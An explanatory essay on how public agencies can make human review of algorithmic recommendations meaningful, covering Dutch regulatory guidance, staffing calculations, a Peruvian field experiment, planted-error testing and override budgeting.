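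The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published the final version of its guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Under the guidance, reviewers should consider relevant factors beyond the data the algorithm used. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the regulator's announcement, gives time constraints and an unclear system as examples of factors that can affect a decision's outcome. The guidance is meant to help organisations design a review and is not a binding standard.

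### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that oversight rules can fail and can also do harm. In his view, most evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking these rules expect. Yet the promise of a check makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools that nobody would trust to decide alone. Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent correction.

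One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing because they still had discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that cannot change any sentence. If the score can change sentences, he thinks the court should have examined more closely whether it was accurate and appropriate, because judges may defer to a score without realizing it.

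Oversight rules also affect who takes the blame. After a facial-recognition system in Detroit led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time. An agency could similarly blame an official for approving a bad recommendation when its managers had allowed three minutes to review the file.

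Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it in high-stakes decisions. It would publish a report showing that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the tool is accurate and fair, and that reviewers can oversee it. The agency would test reviewers in experiments, normally first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool, and would keep monitoring reviewers after launch. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

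The child-protection studies from Allegheny County and Colorado are the best evidence that reviewers can do the job. Green's proposal could accommodate these results, because it would allow a tool once the agency had demonstrated its benefits. But the Colorado evidence came from using the tool in real cases, so a strict requirement for proof beforehand could delay a helpful tool unless agencies were allowed to run similar trials.

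Other researchers focus more on giving reviewers the right conditions. The EDPS paper adopts four from Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, freedom to override, and intentions that suit the role. An official without time to read the information hardly meets the second condition. Laux instead starts from distrust and assumes that reviewers can be biased or careless. His safeguards include written justifications, rotating overseers, shared decisions and a right to challenge the result in court.

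These proposals overlap with Green's, since he also wants agencies to justify their tools and publish the evidence. They differ mainly on what to do without good evidence. Green would leave the decision to people, while an approach based on better conditions for reviewers could allow the tool if the agency designs the review carefully. Green adds that even perfect review would not justify some tools. Police facial recognition, for example, could still expand surveillance even if officers caught every false match.

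His tests would be more useful if agencies ran them at the caseload they planned to impose. The British asylum pilot used pre-screened summaries, so it did not test normal working conditions. An agency would also have to repeat the tests whenever it raised its output target.

### Staffing based on measured checking time

The Dutch draft recommends measuring, before an algorithm goes live, how much time a reviewer needs. An agency could give staff files with known errors and vary the time they have for each. The results below are fictional and assume an office with 600 cases a day, 60 of them with a wrong recommendation.

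| Minutes per case | Share of errors caught | Errors caught per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 24 | 7 |
| 10 | 65% | 39 | 14 |
| 20 | 80% | 48 | 29 |
| 30 | 82% | 49 | 43 |

The number of reviewers needed is the number of cases a day times the minutes per case, divided by the 420 minutes each reviewer works a day. Raising review time from ten minutes to twenty would take another 100 hours of work a day and catch nine more errors, or about 11 hours per error. Raising it from twenty to thirty would take another 100 hours and catch about one more. An asylum office might accept the first increase, but a parking office would not.

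As with the asylum targets, the agency has to measure errors as well as time. It should also have slightly more reviewers than an average day requires, because a backlog from a busy day makes staff hurry the next day.

The best evidence for giving reviewers more time is that secondary drug patents appeared to improve after American examiners got two more hours per application. No agency has published a staffing level based on the share of errors that reviewers of algorithmic recommendations caught.

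### Dividing the work: a field experiment in Peru

A limit on the number of cases can still leave some staff with too little time, because some cases take longer than others. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested two ways of managing workload at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare cases against companies suspected of breaking environmental rules. The agency must drop any case it does not finish within nine months, or up to twelve with an extension, so missing the deadline benefits the company.

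In the second half of 2023, some analysts received their list of cases from managers and others from an algorithm. The algorithm spread the work more evenly and took account of each case's complexity and deadline. Separately, the agency showed suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases. The study covers 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. The experiment is about workload, not deference to a machine, because the software did not recommend what to decide in any case.

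When managers assigned the cases, analysts finished about 40% on time. Analysts working from the algorithm's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case on time, and the gap widened as the backlog grew. Managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts, and they had information the algorithm lacked, such as who wrote well and who was reliable under pressure. The suggested dates raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned.

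Neither change had a detectable effect on fines, on how often companies appealed or on the results of the appeals. This is reassuring but limited evidence about quality, because a company has no reason to appeal if an analyst wrongly lets it off. The agency had also just hired dozens of temporary analysts, which made it especially important to know what each analyst could do. Ferreira and Cermeño León caution that a system in which managers could change the algorithm's assignments might have done better.

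For offices that review recommendations, the experiment suggests measuring caseload in expected minutes rather than files, and letting managers move a difficult case to someone with the skill and time for it. It also indicates that a suggested date can help staff organise their work without an obvious loss of quality. But a suggested date puts much less pressure on staff than a target that can lead to discipline, so the result does not show that strict targets are harmless.

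### Checking agreements as well as overrides

To find errors that its staff accepted, an office can have an experienced colleague take a fresh decision in a random sample of cases where staff accepted the recommendation, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

The time needed to check a sample of accepted recommendations depends on how precisely the office needs to know the error rate. If 2% of accepted recommendations are wrong, a sample of 300 would contain about six errors, and the office could estimate that the true rate was between 0.7% and 4.3%. At twenty minutes per case, checking them would take 100 hours. Halving the uncertainty would require roughly four times as many cases.

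Sampling finds most mistakes too late for the people affected and does nothing for people whose files nobody picks. The EDPS recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, including different groups of people in the sample, and using the results to improve the system. An office that checks some kinds of case more often has to allow for that when it estimates the overall error rate.

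Outside inspectors checking random samples have found many errors that routine checks missed, including in the work of the Philadelphia veterans' official. But no agency has tested whether reviewers become more careful when they know their agreements with an algorithm's output may be checked.

Some agencies might prefer that a second person review every important decision before it takes effect. The AI Act requires this for certain matches by remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. The second reviewer can check the first reviewer's decision or decide without seeing it. The latter avoids the danger that the second reviewer simply trusts the first.

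Giving one reviewer more time can work as well as adding a second. In the fictional office, one reviewer catches 40% of errors in five minutes. Two reviewers working independently for five minutes each would catch 64%, if all errors are equally easy to spot. One reviewer with ten minutes would catch 65%. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the single reviewer with more time would do clearly better.

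### Planting known errors

The Dutch draft suggests testing reviewers through "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or a wrong output to see whether the reviewer objects. Airport security uses a similar test. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts a realistic image of a threat, such as a weapon, into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they noticed it.

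Planting known errors among the cases is the most direct way to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because the office knows in advance which recommendations are wrong. It may also keep reviewers alert, since people pay less attention when errors are rare. If the tool's own error rate were 2%, planting one error in every 100 cases would increase the number of errors reviewers see by half.

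In an office with 600 cases a day, planting six errors a day would take up about 1% of the reviewers' time and produce 120 results after 20 working days. If staff caught 39% of the planted errors, the office could be fairly confident that their true detection rate was between 30% and 48%. By planting errors on both busy and quiet days, it could also find out whether its own staff miss more when the caseload is heavier.

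With ten reviewers, however, each would have seen only 12 planted errors, far too few to judge individual performance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. The office should therefore use the results to adjust caseloads and training, not to rank staff, and count the planted cases towards the output target so that nobody loses time by handling them properly.

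Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the real ones. If the usual mistake in an office is a sentence missing from a long summary, a test that uses blatant contradictions would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Managers also have to use invented people in the planted cases, or intercept each case before it affects anyone. No benefits, visa or asylum agency has published a test of this method. The fault in Allegheny County's software accidentally produced similar evidence.

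### Reasons for both choices

Asking reviewers for a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the output would stop agreement from being the quicker choice, but writing reasons takes time. In the fictional office described at the beginning, with ten reviewers and 600 cases, spending one minute on the reason for each decision would take ten hours a day, about a seventh of the reviewers' time. If giving reasons did not improve the checks, the reviewers would catch about 21 errors instead of 23.

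A less time-consuming version would require a reason for every override but for only one in ten acceptances, chosen at random after the reviewer has decided. Reviewers would then have to be ready to justify any acceptance. Overriding would still take longer on average, so the office should also keep the required explanation short.

Explanations can become a formality. Visa officers in Croydon pasted in standard text, and veterans' staff could justify some overrides by picking a reason from a list. Asking reviewers which document supports their decision would be better than asking whether they considered the evidence, because the answer is easy to check. No agency has compared a rule that requires reasons whether reviewers agree or disagree with the algorithm with one that requires reasons only when they disagree.

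An equal rule also won't help if staff expect trouble for disagreeing with the algorithm. During the pilot in Poland's job centres, a trainer told staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it", according to research cited by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The Dutch draft advises against punishing reviewers for mistakes they make when overriding an algorithm, though it accepts that wrong decisions may still have consequences.

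### Overrides as a limited budget

Even an official who is free to disagree may not be able to do so every time. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who can make only a certain number of overrides in a given period, so each one leaves fewer for later cases. Overrides may be limited because a better programme has few places, for example, or because a manager has time to approve only some exceptions.

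The caseworker should override a recommendation only if the benefit is at least as great as the expected value of saving the override for later. Imagine a caseworker with one override left and two cases to decide. In the second case, there is a 50% chance that an override would bring no benefit, a 25% chance of a benefit of 4 and a 25% chance of a benefit of 20. The expected value of waiting is therefore

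0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 6.

If overriding the first recommendation would bring a benefit of 4, the caseworker should save the override. Suppose an override in the second case would bring either no benefit or a benefit of 12, with equal chances. The expected value is still 6, but the caseworker should use the override on the first case whenever it would bring the usual benefit of 12. Caseworkers should wait when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use overrides early when most of the worthwhile cases matter about equally.

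Multiplying all the benefits by 100 would not change the caseworker's choices, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of cases. In their model, a low override rate therefore does not show that the caseworker thinks the cases are unimportant.

The researchers compared the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either an emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offered more support but had few places. The caseworkers had no algorithm, so the researchers worked out a typical placement rule from 34 facts about each household and counted any departure from it as an override.

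Overrides depended on which places were free. When the rule pointed to transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter instead fell by about 5% for each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of any override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The model could explain a burst of early overrides, but so could the different mix of cases that builds up over a weekend, and the researchers do not claim to know which explanation is right.

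Before paying for more review time, an agency should check that its staff can act on what they find. If caseworkers have nowhere better to send a household, more time to study the file will not help that household. More time also will not help if overrides need approval from a manager who is too busy to give it.

### Credit for a justified deferral

Staff who process American veterans' claims may get little or no work credit for deferring a claim to get more evidence. Basing the credit on the time a deferral normally takes would remove that penalty. If a decision takes 90 minutes and earns one credit, a justified deferral that normally takes an hour would earn two-thirds of a credit.

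Someone has to decide which deferrals are justified. Checking all of them would create another queue, but checking a random sample would take less time. The agency could also ask staff who defer a file to name the missing document and explain why it could change the result. This would help the next person who handles the file and make it harder to defer one merely because it was difficult.

The agency has to accept that its output will look lower, at least at first. Fewer appeals and repeat claims may make up for some of the lost output, but nobody has measured how much. The veterans' department has not published a comparison of how different deferral credits affected decision accuracy.

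### More time for uncertain cases

An agency that cannot fully check every case can concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence level for each result and pass unclear cases to a person, for example when someone's income records contradict the income they declared.

Giving full checks to the cases that the software marks as uncertain could catch many more errors without extra staff. In the fictional office, the software might mark 150 of the 600 cases, including 40 of the 60 that contain errors. If staff fully check all 150 and spend their remaining time on the others, they will catch about 37 errors a day instead of 23. If the marks are unrelated to where the errors are, staff will still catch about 23.

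But staff would catch only about five of the 20 errors in results that the software rated as high-confidence. Those errors may also affect some groups more than others. If the software wrongly gives high confidence ratings to its results for applicants from one country, for instance, those applicants will routinely get the shortest review, as happened with Britain's green-rated visa cases.

The Colorado trial and the alien-medicine experiment give some support for concentrating on difficult cases. But the researchers identified those cases, and the software did not have to flag where it was likely to be wrong. No agency has published a test of whether its reviewers catch more errors when they divide their time according to a tool's own uncertainty.

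An agency that tries it should set aside time to fully check a random sample of the cases that the software marked as certain. Fully checking 5% of the 450 such cases in the example would take staff about seven hours a day, a tenth of their working time. Most of those checks would find nothing wrong, but they would show whether the software's confidence was justified and whether its mistakes affected some groups of people more than others.
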